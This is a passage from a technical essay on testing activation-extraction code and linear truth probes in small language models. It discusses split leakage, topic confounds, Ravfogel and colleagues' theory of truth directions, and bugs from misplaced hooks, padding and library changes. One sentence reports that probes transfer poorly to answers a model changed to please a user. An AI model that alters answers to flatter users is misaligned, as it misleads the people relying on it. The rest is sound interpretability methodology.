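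The "likely" texts would need to be rebuilt for a small model, because a token that LLaMA-13B ranks first may rank fifth for a 0.5B model, and one it ranks hundredth may rank three-hundredth. The correlations in the table also come from a 70B model. A smaller model has learned fewer of the facts, so its probabilities should correlate less strongly with truth.

Text probability, like the association between names, does little harm in a test of extraction code, because it has to come from the model. The remaining risk is that it is available in many parts of the model, so code that mistakenly stored the output scores instead of the residual stream at a middle layer might also pass. A high score on cities shows that the vectors came from a working model that had read the statement, but not which part of the model they came from.

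### Why both members of a pair belong in the same split

When a random split puts one statement of an opposite-label pair in the training set and the other in the test set, as in the cities dataset, the leakage lowers the score. Researchers usually worry that leakage will inflate it.

A probe that learns only the label it saw with each city would score far below chance. With 80 percent of the statements in the training set, a test statement's partner is in that set about 80 percent of the time, and the probe repeats the partner's label, which is wrong. In the remaining 20 percent it is right half the time, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Real probes also learn something useful, so the effect is smaller, but it could explain why the text-only floors for cities and neg_cities are 0.46 and 0.45 rather than 0.50.

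The danger is greatest when the code reads the wrong token, such as the city's name. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so the activation there doesn't depend on the country, which comes later, and the true and false statements have identical vectors. If both are in the same split, they always get the same score, so the AUC on the test set is exactly 0.500 and the control correctly fails. If they are in different splits, a probe with many coordinates can memorise the city's vector with one label and then be tested on the same vector with the other label. This pushes the AUC below 0.5, and the developer may conclude that the code works and the direction is merely reversed.

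An AUC below 0.5 is therefore evidence of signal only if the split keeps pairs together. Larger groups must also stay together. In a dataset that combines cities with neg_cities, each city has four statements, and all four should be on the same side of the split.

Leakage between the training and test sets inflates the score when related statements share a label. If "Paris is the capital of France" is in the training set and "The capital of France is Paris" is in the test set, a probe can memorise the fact from the first and use it to classify the second. The number comparisons have a similar weakness because each number word occurs in dozens of statements. Putting "x is larger than y" and "y is larger than x" in the same set wouldn't help much. One would have to leave some number words out of the training set.

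Vicidomini keeps each pair within one fold, which removes this problem for pairs but not for topics. Statements about two people whose mother tongue is Swedish can still be split between the training and test sets. This is harmless as long as "Swedish" appears equally often in true and false statements.

### Mixed topics

Topic can partly separate true statements from false ones if some topics contain more true statements than others. Suppose 70 percent of the statements about cities are true, but only 30 percent of those about animals. A classifier can then be right 70 percent of the time by recognising the topic alone. Topic is one of the easiest things to read from activations, even at the wrong layer or at many wrong token positions, so badly broken code could also reach 70 percent. Having equal numbers of true and false statements within every topic, rather than only overall, prevents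 this.

Topic can also hide a separation, even with balanced labels. Suppose that true statements score δ higher than false ones on average within a topic, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and that the topics' average scores differ with standard deviation s. If the dataset contains many topics, the AUC over all statements is approximately

Φ(δ / √(2(σ² + s²)))

Suppose true statements score δ = 2 higher on average than false ones on the same topic, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ = 1. If the topics have the same mean score, the AUROC is 0.92. If the topic means vary with a standard deviation of s = 2, it falls to 0.74, although true and false statements are as easy to separate within each topic as before. Comparing each true statement only with its own false partner would still give 0.92, as would first subtracting each topic's mean, which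 Bürger and colleagues did in the larger models.

A harder problem is that the truth direction can differ between topics. Vicidomini compared CounterFact with a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 250 pairs for each.

| Dataset | Single-axis AUC | Full-probe AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

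The full probe lost almost nothing, while the single axis lost about half of its advantage over chance. Vicidomini's interpretation is that a single direction has to work for all the material, whereas the full probe can combine several directions. The size of this effect is uncertain because TruthfulQA is also harder. By a descriptive measure, the single axis had an AUC of 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone and 0.795 on CounterFact alone. The average is about 0.73, so mixing the material seems to account for about 0.09 of the drop and the harder questions for the rest.

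People wrote TruthfulQA's true and false answers, and they may have phrased the two differently, for instance by hedging more in the true ones. The full probe has 1,536 weights and can pick up such differences. Without a text-only floor for the mixture, it is unclear how much of the probe's 0.841 score depends on the model's knowledge.

### One axis for each kind of fact

In the third part of the preprint, Vicidomini fits a separate axis to each of 33 kinds of fact from CounterFact, such as mother tongue, manufacturer, continent and sporting position, using 60 pairs for each. The cosine between two axes shows whether the direction that separates true from false in one kind also works for the other. This gives 33 × 32/2 = 528 cosines in each model.

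Some of the cosines are negative, whereas all would be close to 1 if one truth direction worked for every kind of fact. An axis fitted to one kind would therefore swap true and false on some other kind. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, so flipping a few axes can remove some of the negative cosines, but not always all of them. Among any three axes, flipping one changes the sign of two of the three pairwise cosines, so the product of the three keeps its sign. If that product is negative, no choice of signs makes all three cosines positive.

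Vicidomini calls the share of such triples "frustration". Unrelated axes would give about 50 percent.

| Model | Triples that cannot agree |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.5% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.9% |
| Granite-1b-a400m | 29.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 30.5% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 5.0% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 1.7% |

The five models near one billion parameters have far fewer conflicts than unrelated axes would, so their axes for different kinds of fact do have something in common. But they have far more conflicts than the two Gemma models. Gemma-2-2b-it has the fewest conflicts and, of all fourteen models, the smallest gap between the single axis and the full probe. Some of the conflicts are probably noise, because a model's axis is nearly random for any kind of fact it hasn't learned, and OLMo-2-1B hasn't learned most of the 33 kinds.

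A direction fitted to several kinds of statement together can mostly reflect just one of them. In an earlier run on a Qwen model, using statements without closing periods, Vicidomini fitted one direction to eight kinds. It had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for continents, which pointed the opposite way from the directions for languages. A control that used this direction could score well on continents and below chance on languages, even if every activation had been extracted correctly.

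The pattern of cosines is similar across models. Vicidomini correlated each model's table of cosines with every other model's, using only kinds of fact that both models could separate with an AUC above 0.6. All 91 correlations between the fourteen models were positive, and they averaged 0.798 after a correction for sampling noise. The loss from mixing is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, and switching to another small model won't reliably avoid it.

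The layer 0 check on this result confirms only that the periods are in place. With a closing period, every difference within a pair is zero at layer 0. An SVD of zeros has no direction to find, and the software can return the same default vector each time. This could explain why all 528 cosines were exactly 1, from which Vicidomini infers that the embeddings contain no structure by kind of fact. Block 2, an early layer, is a better test because surface features of the sentences would probably show up there as well. The correlations between models averaged only 0.027 at that block, so the similarity must arise during the model's processing.

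The simplest solution for a control is to use one kind of fact at a time. The cities dataset already does this, with a single relation and a single template. CounterFact works better as separate small tests, one per kind of fact, than as one large test, though with 60 pairs per kind, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.05.

### Rewording and sentence length

The exact phrasing matters even within one topic. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the surface form of statements while keeping their content, and measured how well true statements could still be separated from false ones. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families. They used four datasets. True-False contains simple statements on six topics, such as cities and animals. For MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, they made statements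 by joining questions to a right or a wrong answer.

They added between one and five typing errors, put a stray punctuation mark after every 5 to 25 characters, reordered the words in the style of the film character Yoda, or translated the text into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels. For each version they trained new probes on the changed statements, so a lower AUC can't be the result of training a probe only on the original wording.

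To put the changes on one scale, they used perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

They then fitted a line to the AUC as a function of average perplexity. A steeper negative slope means that the separation disappears faster. As well as a linear probe and a small neural network, they tested P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is correct and uses the probability of its answer. The results for the Llama models on True-False were:

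| Model | AUC on original text | Slope, linear probe | Slope, neural network | Slope, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

In the 8B model, typing errors, punctuation and unusual word order lowered the AUC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation also lowered the AUC but hardly raised perplexity. Negation had no effect on the activation probes. The separation also declined at a similar rate on MMLU questions the model had answered correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the decline.

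The 1B model's AUC of 0.59 is low for such easy statements, but it may measure how badly the model answers a question about truth and be weak evidence about its activations. Haller and colleagues don't make clear which of the three methods the figure belongs to. They left the model out of their comparison of sizes, saying that a low starting point makes the slope look flat, but only P(True) has a flat slope for this model. The neural network's slope is steeper at 1B than at 3B or 8B, which would be odd if its AUC had started only 0.09 above chance. Vicidomini's full probe reached 0.831 on the base version of the same model, with harder facts.

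A flat slope can also mislead because a probe that failed to train and returned the same score every time would produce one. For Gemma-3-4B, the linear probe had a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets. This could reflect either a perfectly stable representation or a failed probe, so the slope can be interpreted only alongside the starting AUC.

A control should use the published statements exactly as they are, because changing capital letters, translating the text or wrapping it in a chat format may lower the score even when the activations are extracted correctly. A drop in the score may also reveal a real fault, such as code that inserts stray characters or damages accents in city names.

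Sentence length can also be a cue. If true statements tend to be longer, perhaps because the writer qualified them, a probe can succeed by detecting token position. Even code that read only a padding token might pass the control if that token's vector varied with sentence length. A quick check is to compute the AUC using token count as the score, which should give a value close to 0.5.

Length also affects how strong the signal is, but only weakly in short sentences. In four small models, Vicidomini found that a sentence's length had a correlation of −0.12 to −0.23 with the size of the difference within its pair. Long passages are more fragile. In Haller and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, the three MMLU history topics with the longest texts, averaging 215 to 247 in length, had slopes between −1.80 and −2.04, while most topics with an average below 60 had slopes between 0 and −1. On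 the original text, the AUC for the history topics was still 0.81 to 0.83. College mathematics, with much shorter questions, had an AUC of 0.52, so a developer who chose that topic would have seen correct code fail even in an 8B model.

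## Why a truth direction forms and why it may be weak

A language model learns only to predict the next token, and nobody tells it which statements in its training text are true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one way this training could still produce a truth direction. They work it out for a one-layer model, so applying it to a model with a billion parameters is an extrapolation.

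### Why tracking truth improves prediction

Ravfogel and colleagues assume that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, it is more likely than most pages to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.09 percent of the events were false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09 percent. This evidence is indirect because a "false" event here is one that the article presents as not having happened, so the attack in a true sentence such as "The army did not attack" would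 count as false.

The assumption holds exactly in the artificial training data. Each example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". The function g maps each subject to its correct attribute. A hidden variable T is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. If T = 1, then y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′). If T = 0, both attributes are random draws from a set of |A| attributes.

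Suppose a model has memorised g and must predict y′. If it ignores y, the best it can do is to give g(x′) the probability

ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

in every example. If it checks whether y = g(x), it can be sure of g(x′) in true examples and spread its probability evenly in false ones. When there are many attributes, checking lowers the average loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) by

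−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and about 0.01 bits at ρ = 0.999. Text that is almost always true therefore gives a model little reason to track truth.

### How one layer separates true from false

At the token y, the attention layer averages what x and y each contribute. Write e for a token's input vector and u for the output direction that makes a token more probable. In the trained model, x contributes u for its correct attribute and subtracts its own e. The attribute y contributes e for the subject it belongs to, which is g⁻¹(y), and subtracts its own u. If all four parts have strength 1, the sum is

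−e(x) + e(g⁻¹(y)) + u(g(x)) − u(y)

For a true statement, g⁻¹(y) is x and g(x) is y, so everything cancels. For a false one, four perpendicular vectors remain.

The leftover vectors make a false statement's activation longer. Layer normalisation rescales every activation to the same length, which turns this difference in length into a linear difference. The activation contains half of the sum above, the token's own vector and a vector for its position, the last two each of length 1. A true statement's activation has length √2. For a false statement, the leftovers add 4 × ¼ = 1 to the squared length, so the length is √3. After division by the length, the position coordinate is 1/√2 = 0.71 for true statements and 1/√3 = 0.58 for false ones, so a threshold between these values separates them.

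Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate the true statements from the false ones. The subject and the attribute each add a fixed vector, so the activations for "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" have the same sum as those for "France, Tokyo" and "Japan, Paris". Any linear probe therefore gives the two true statements the same total score as the two false ones, so no threshold can have both true statements above it and both false ones below it.

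Normalisation also helps the model use the signal. It scales up shorter activations more, so the model assigns a higher probability to g(x′) after a true statement than after a false one.

### Facts first, separation later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model in which nothing was fixed in advance, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes, 256 coordinates per activation and ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, it completed more than 99 percent of the true examples correctly, but it was just as confident in g(x′) after a false statement as after a true one. A linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when it improved abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false statements.

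The order makes sense because the model can't compare y with g(x) until it has stored g(x). Ravfogel and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the model, that the first training step links subjects to their attributes and that the cancelling parts appear in the next two steps.

The delay grew as ρ approached 1. Separation still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1, although the simplified theory predicts it at both values. When every training example is true, a model that can adjust its attention learns to ignore the first statement.

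They also trained small transformers with two, five or nine layers on sentences from CounterFact, one kind of fact at a time, pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. Again the models memorised the facts first. In the example they show, about where people work, the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly by the end of training. These models are much smaller than a billion-parameter model, so a low parameter count does not by itself prevent a truth direction from forming. In the artificial data, separation at x′ failed only at the narrowest width they tried, 32 coordinates.

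The truth signal was much stronger at x′, where the model is about to predict another attribute, than at y, where the first statement ends. Whether a statement is true helps the model only when it has to predict another one, so a control that reads activations at the end of an isolated statement could measure a weaker signal than the model can compute. With three layers, however, the model computed the signal at y and then copied it to x′ in four of five training runs.

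### Checks on pretrained models

In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe separated true from false CounterFact sentences with more than 95 percent accuracy in all middle and late layers. The model assigned 4.55 times less probability to a person's correct language when its context contained two false sentences than when it contained two true ones. Adding the difference-in-means direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. These results match what the co-occurrence idea predicts, but they don't show that it explains how the direction formed.

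Ravfogel and colleagues tested the two phases more directly using saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. At each checkpoint, they measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe classified the surrounding statements as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
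| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a more gradual version of the two phases here, but the resemblance is weak. By step 20,000, the model completed three-quarters as many facts as it would at the end, and the AUC had covered about three-quarters of the distance from 0.5 to its final value. Memorisation and separation grew together, without the long delay seen in the one-layer model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data, so some are always in an early phase. They also found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers.

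Wu and Wei measured a similar improvement in OLMo-3, using a million labels at each checkpoint. In the 7B model, the AUC rose from 0.714 after 10,000 steps to 0.849 at the end of the first training stage and 0.889 in the released base model. In the 32B model, it rose from 0.823 after 15,000 steps to 0.897 and then 0.928. Two models of the same size can therefore have different AUCs because one trained for longer. But longer training also teaches a model more facts, so these results can't show whether the truth signal develops separately from knowledge.

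### What this suggests for a model with a billion parameters

The theory sets no minimum number of parameters. What follows for a 1B model is an inference from the mechanism.

If the model has not stored a fact, it has nothing to compare the statement with, and no probe can tell the true version from the false one except by wording or plausibility. This limits the AUC. Suppose a model has stored a share k of the facts, separates those perfectly and carries no information about the rest. Only comparisons between two unstored statements are then left to chance, so the best possible AUC is

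1 − (1 − k)²/2

which is 0.995 for k = 0.9 and 0.755 for k = 0.3. On easy facts, then, missing knowledge should hardly matter, while on CounterFact it could account for most of a low score.

Vicidomini's know-rates allow a rough comparison. In four of the five models near one billion parameters, the full probe's AUC was 0.02 to 0.08 above this limit. Those models probably have partial knowledge that the know-rate doesn't count, for example that a person is more likely to speak Swedish than Korean. In the fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, the full probe's AUC was only 0.644, well below the limit of 0.776.

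One would expect a score that far below the limit from a model that had stored facts but not yet formed a readable truth signal, like the one-layer model after 1,000 batches. The score could also mean that lucky guesses inflated the know-rate, or that 400 training sentences were too few for the probe.

Even if a 1B model has a truth signal for each kind of fact, those signals may not share a direction. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each model on a single relation and left generalisation between relations to future work. Their theory explains why true and false statements about capitals might separate, but not why the same direction should work for chemical symbols. It also covers only facts that a model can recall, not ones it has to calculate. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes separated true from false for simple factual statements in early to middle layers, but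 for equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" only in much later layers, after enough layers to calculate the answer.

### A direction with little variance

A low score may also come from the method used to find the direction. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) assumes that "a direction that clusters examples well should have high variance". It takes the difference between the activations of two opposite versions of each example, then finds the top principal component of these differences. This component often tracks truth. Without the subtraction, the activations still vary by topic, and the assumption can easily fail.

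Suppose true and false statements average 1 and −1 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. The two classes hardly overlap, and the variance along that direction is 1 + 0.25² ≈ 1.06. If topic varies along another direction with a standard deviation of 5, its variance is 25, so the top principal component follows topic rather than truth. Bürger and colleagues raised the share of variance along their two truth directions from about 10 percent to more than 60 percent by centring the activations and averaging them within each class.

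Low variance also makes it hard to compare directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare two probes with weights a and b by

aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is a cosine that gives little weight to coordinates that hardly vary. For example, let a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), with variances of 1 and 0.01 in the two coordinates. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes are opposed. The corrected one is 0.83, because the coordinate they disagree about has almost no effect on any score. In Llama-3.3-70B, the corrected cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, and the ordinary cosine 56 percent.

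### Several directions for different topics

A model may instead represent truth along different directions for different material. Suppose two topics have true-minus-false differences of (3, 0) and (0, 1). The single axis points along the larger difference, in the direction (1, 0), so it separates true from false statements in the first topic but leaves the second at chance. A probe with weights (1, 1) separates them in both topics, provided the statements don't scatter much. But training a probe on the first topic alone cannot reveal the second direction.

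Ying and colleagues argue that models have both general and topic-specific truth directions. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to please a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so poor transfer between two datasets doesn't prove that they share no direction. When the researchers removed four general directions from the activations, probes could still classify the topic they had been trained on but fell towards chance on the others.

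Vicidomini suggests that the single axis falls short of the full probe because a model represents facts it has learned along a clear direction, while the signal for facts it hasn't learned is spread over many overlapping features. But the gap was only 0.011 wider on CounterFact than on familiar facts, which is less than the sampling error. The much wider gap on mixed datasets is more consistent with topic-specific directions.

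### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Single axis | Full probe | Transfer between topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has not stored the facts | Low | Low, but high on the facts it can complete | Good only for facts it has stored |
| It has stored the facts but has no truth signal yet | Near chance | Near chance, even on facts it can complete | Near chance |
| It has one truth direction with low variance | Low if the members of a pair differ more in some other way | High, given enough labels | Good |
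| Each topic has its own direction | High on one topic, low on a mixture | High on the topics it was trained on | Poor |

If a model has both general and topic-specific truth directions, a probe trained on one topic may transfer poorly to others, but a probe trained on many topics should also work on a topic left out of training.

The logistic probe's high accuracy on cities in Qwen2.5-0.5B rules out the first two explanations for those statements. The difference-in-means direction is much less accurate, as one would expect if truth accounts for little of the variance. Distinguishing one weak direction from several topic-specific ones would require training a probe on several topics and testing it on another, using only facts that the model can complete.

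## Telling faulty extraction code from a weak truth direction

Correct code can produce a low truth score when a small model hasn't learned the facts, or when it represents truth along different directions for different topics. A low score is evidence of a bug only to the extent that faulty code produces it more often than correct code does.

### How much a failure reveals

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from measurements. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new pipelines have a serious fault, and that 95 percent of those, or 190, fail the truth test. If sound code fails 5 percent of the time, 40 of the other 800 pipelines fail as well. The share of failing pipelines that have a fault is then

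190 / (190 + 40) = 0.83

If sound code fails 60 percent of the time, 480 sound pipelines fail, and the share is

190 / (190 + 480) = 0.28

In the first case, a failure raises the probability of a fault from 0.20 to 0.83, so the developer should look for a bug. In the second case, the code is probably fine.

In general, let p be the probability of a fault before the test, a the chance that faulty code fails and b the chance that sound code fails. After a failure, the probability of a fault is

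pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

For a given p, the result depends only on the ratio a/b, which is 19 in the first case and about 1.6 in the second.

A pass is informative in both cases. Even when sound code fails 60 percent of the time, 320 sound pipelines pass and only 10 faulty ones do, so a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 0.20 to 0.03. Passing a truth test in a small model can therefore be good evidence that the code works, even when failing the test is poor evidence of a fault.

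The test depends on faulty code rarely passing. Suppose the labels can be predicted from the wording, as in the number comparisons, and the faulty code's output still carries information about the wording, as it might with random weights. Faulty and sound code could then both pass 95 percent of the time. Of the 1,000 pipelines, 10 faulty and 40 sound ones would fail, and 190 faulty and 760 sound ones would pass. In both groups 20 percent are faulty, so the result provides no information about whether a pipeline has a fault.

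The value of a also depends on the kind of fault, so it helps to know which faults occur in practice.

### Faults that developers have documented

**Hooks can be in the wrong place.** A hook is a small function that copies the output of one part of a model whenever that part runs. Vicidomini used hooks to capture the two vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream, one from attention and one from the feed-forward network. In Qwen and Llama models, these vectors are the direct outputs of the two parts. Gemma-2 normalises each output before adding it, so the same hooks capture the vectors before normalisation instead of the ones the layer adds.

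An identity check showed the problem. If h is the residual stream before a layer, h′ the stream after it, and a and f the two captured vectors, then h′ − h should equal a + f. With the hooks that work for Qwen, the median relative error on Gemma-2 was 0.94, so the mismatch was almost as large as the layer's update, h′ − h. When Vicidomini moved the hooks to the outputs of the extra normalisation steps, the error fell to 8 × 10⁻⁸.

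This mistake is easy to make because different models use the same module name for different operations. In Gemma-2, "post_attention_layernorm" normalises the attention output, but in Llama and Qwen it normalises the input to the feed-forward network. Vicidomini's code ignores the name and checks whether a model has normalisation both before and after the feed-forward network.

A truth test could easily miss this fault. The extra normalisation only rescales the vector and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, so a linear probe might separate true from false statements about as well with it as without it. Code that reads the complete residual stream avoids the problem.

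Reblitz-Richardson found a similar fault in OLMo-3, another model that normalises outputs before adding them. The code added up the contributions of all the model's parts along one direction and divided the sum by the actual total. The ratio should have been 1 but was 3.05. The existing check accepted any ratio of at least 0.90, so it missed the error. Reblitz-Richardson included the normalisation, which gave a ratio of 0.9999, and changed the check to accept only ratios from 0.90 to 1.10. OLMo-2 has the same design, so anyone who splits OLMo-2-1B into its parts faces this problem.

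A constant in the model's configuration can also break the identity. Granite models multiply both contributions by a fixed number before adding them. Vicidomini mentions that one of his checks rejected a whole architecture until he accounted for such a constant, and Granite is probably the one he means.

Correct code can fail the identity check if the model runs in a 16-bit format. Between 64 and 128, for example, the common format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5. If a coordinate is 100 and attention adds 0.2, the result rounds back to 100. The hook records 0.2, but the residual stream doesn't change. Vicidomini therefore ran the identity checks in 32-bit precision and used bfloat16 only to extract activations. He also judged the check by the median error, because the relative error becomes very large wherever a layer adds almost nothing.

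**Changes in a library.** Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that an update to Hugging Face's Transformers library caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Since version 4.54, layers in Qwen and Llama models return a plain array of activations. Earlier versions returned a tuple, a container whose first element was that array.

The bugs can be silent because taking the first element is valid in both versions. In the old version this returns the activations of every statement in the batch, but in the new one it returns only those of the first statement. If the next line selects the last token, the code gets a single vector and may copy it to every statement without an error. All statements then get the same score, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

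In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) report a timing fault in their own code. Their hooks were meant to record activations only from the prompt, but stayed on while the model wrote its answer and recorded those tokens too. The code now switches the hooks off before the answer begins, and an automated test checks this.

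Hugging Face's list of hidden states can begin with the embeddings, so GPT-2 has 13 entries for its 12 layers. In the forum thread *Last layer hidden state*, a user noted this and asked whether the last entry comes before or after the model's final normalisation. Code written on the wrong assumption will normalise that state twice or not at all.

**Token positions.** In another thread, *Getting the same embedding from llama 2 class token for any input*, a user extracted the first token's activation from LLaMA-2-7B and got the same vector for every sentence. A reply points out that the tokenizer adds a start token. The model processes text from left to right, so nothing in the sentence can affect that token's activation. This fault also gives an AUC of exactly 0.5.

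**Padding.** To process several statements at once, the tokenizer fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. Suppose it pads a 9-token statement to 12 tokens. If the padding goes on the right, code that reads the last position gets a padding token. If it goes on the left, the last position is correct, but code that reads the ninth position gets the sixth real token. Ghosh and colleagues avoid both errors by selecting the last token that isn't padding.

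Padding errors are especially easy to mistake for a weak truth direction. They affect only the statements that need padding, so the score may fall only partway to chance. Running each statement by itself removes the padding, and a clear rise in the score would reveal the error.

### A diagnostic order

The checks below that have exact answers come first, because correct code should almost never fail them. The truth test comes last, after the other checks have ruled out some explanations for a low score.

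| Check | Result if the code is sound | Main faults it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identities | Agreement up to rounding error | Wrong layer, token or hook; missing scale factor |
| Planted direction | A score calculated in advance | Errors in labels, splits, probe or AUC |
| Language or sentiment | Chance at layer 0, near 1 later | Activations unrelated to the text or matched to the wrong statements |
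| Larger model | Close to the published score | An analysis that misses even a clear truth direction |
| Completing the facts | Mostly correct completions | Untrained weights; facts the model doesn't know |
| Truth test | A score in the expected range | Faults that appear only in the full procedure |

### Exact identities

The simplest check is to compare a token's vector at layer 0, before the first layer runs, with its row in the model's embedding table. The two should be equal. If they differ, the code that selects activations is reading the wrong token or the wrong layer.

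This check should cover the answer word as well as the closing period. In a Llama or Qwen model, every period has the same vector at layer 0, so a match there doesn't show that the activation came from the right statement. In GPT-2, the developer has to add the position vector before comparing. Some models also scale their embeddings. The documentation of Modular, which makes software for running models, lists a multiplier applied to each embedding after the lookup, with a default of 1.

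The identity h′ − h = a + f extends the check to every layer. It catches misplaced hooks. It also catches wrong layer numbers, because the contributions of layer 12 won't match the change across layer 13. If the check fails in 16-bit precision, the developer should repeat it in 32-bit before looking for a bug.

The last identity is that applying the final normalisation to the last state and multiplying by the output matrix should reproduce the model's logits, the scores from which it calculates the probability of each next token. Trying this with and without the normalisation answers the GPT-2 user's question for any model. A scale factor may be involved here too, since Modular's documentation also lists a number that divides the logits.

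Comparing the logits between two libraries is also useful. Dumas notes that TransformerLens reimplements each model, which can introduce small differences from the original. Dumas's library, nnterp, uses Hugging Face's implementation and, whenever it loads a model, runs checks such as whether arrays have the expected shapes and whether changing an activation changes the output. These checks caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day, but Dumas warns that subtle bugs can still get past them.

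When comparing two sets of activations, the developer should check each coordinate separately, because a few much larger coordinates can bring the cosine close to 1 even for the wrong vectors. In Reblitz-Richardson's measurements, a single coordinate accounted for 59 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Two directions fitted to different moral datasets had a cosine of 0.90 in the Qwen model, largely for this reason.

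Linear CKA, a common measure of similarity between sets of activations, has a different limitation, which is that it can't detect a bad map from one set to the other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* fitted a map from one model's activations to another's and then rotated the map at random. R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than predicting the average, fell to about −0.96. The CKA score didn't change, because CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the map.

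Exact identities hold for any text and any weights, so they can't detect shuffled labels, the wrong dataset or a model that never loaded its trained weights.

### A planted direction

Labels, splits and probes are easier to test on activations with a known difference. The developer assigns random labels to real activations and adds δu to those labelled "true", where u is a direction of length one. If the scores along u are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the AUC along u should be

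Φ(δ / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of 1.81σ gives an AUC of 0.90, and a shift of 0.74σ gives 0.70. The fitted direction will usually do somewhat worse than u, particularly with few statements and many coordinates.

The weaker shift tests whether the analysis can detect a signal about as strong as those small models often have. If a probe can't find a planted direction with a true AUC of 0.70, its failure to find a truth direction of similar strength is little evidence that the model lacks one. The developer then needs more statements or a simpler probe.

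Adding the shift after extraction tests only the analysis. To test the extraction code as well, the developer can make the change inside the model, at one token and one layer, and subtract the activations of an ordinary run. The difference should be

- zero at every earlier layer
- zero at every earlier token
- δu at the chosen layer and token

The measured difference will be zero if the code reads one layer too early. If it reads one layer too late, the difference will generally not equal δu, because the next layer has already processed the change.

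Other software projects also test their code on known answers. *Interpreto* (2025) describes a library for explaining model predictions, with unit tests for every function and sanity checks on models the developers built by hand. Vicidomini tested one of his comparisons on artificial data with a planted axis before applying it to real activations. In a physics example from *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the code inferred a hidden charge of 1.192 from an imbalance in the data, when the true value was 1.200.

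### Language and sentiment

A planted direction doesn't show that the activations reflect the text, so a developer needs to test for a property that even a small model almost certainly represents, such as whether a sentence is in English or French, or whether a film review is positive or negative.

*SteerCheck* (2026) studied steering, adding a direction to the activations to change what a model writes. It used language as a positive control, chosen before opening the data for the confirming test. In each model, the language control exceeded its threshold by more than a direction for reducing toxic text did. This is some evidence that language is an easy property, but a developer can't use a steering result to predict a probe's AUC.

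Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on small models to predict a different property: whether ten sampled answers to the same question would disagree. For trivia questions from the PopQA dataset, probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 after the first or second layer and about 0.94 at the best layer. A classifier that used only the words of the question scored 0.88 to 0.89. The early signal may therefore come from the wording, in which case it would not be evidence of self-knowledge. It is still encouraging for an extraction control, because it suggests that a linear probe can easily read the wording from a 1.5B model's activations. Language and sentiment should be at least as easy to read, since a few words are usually enough to identify them.

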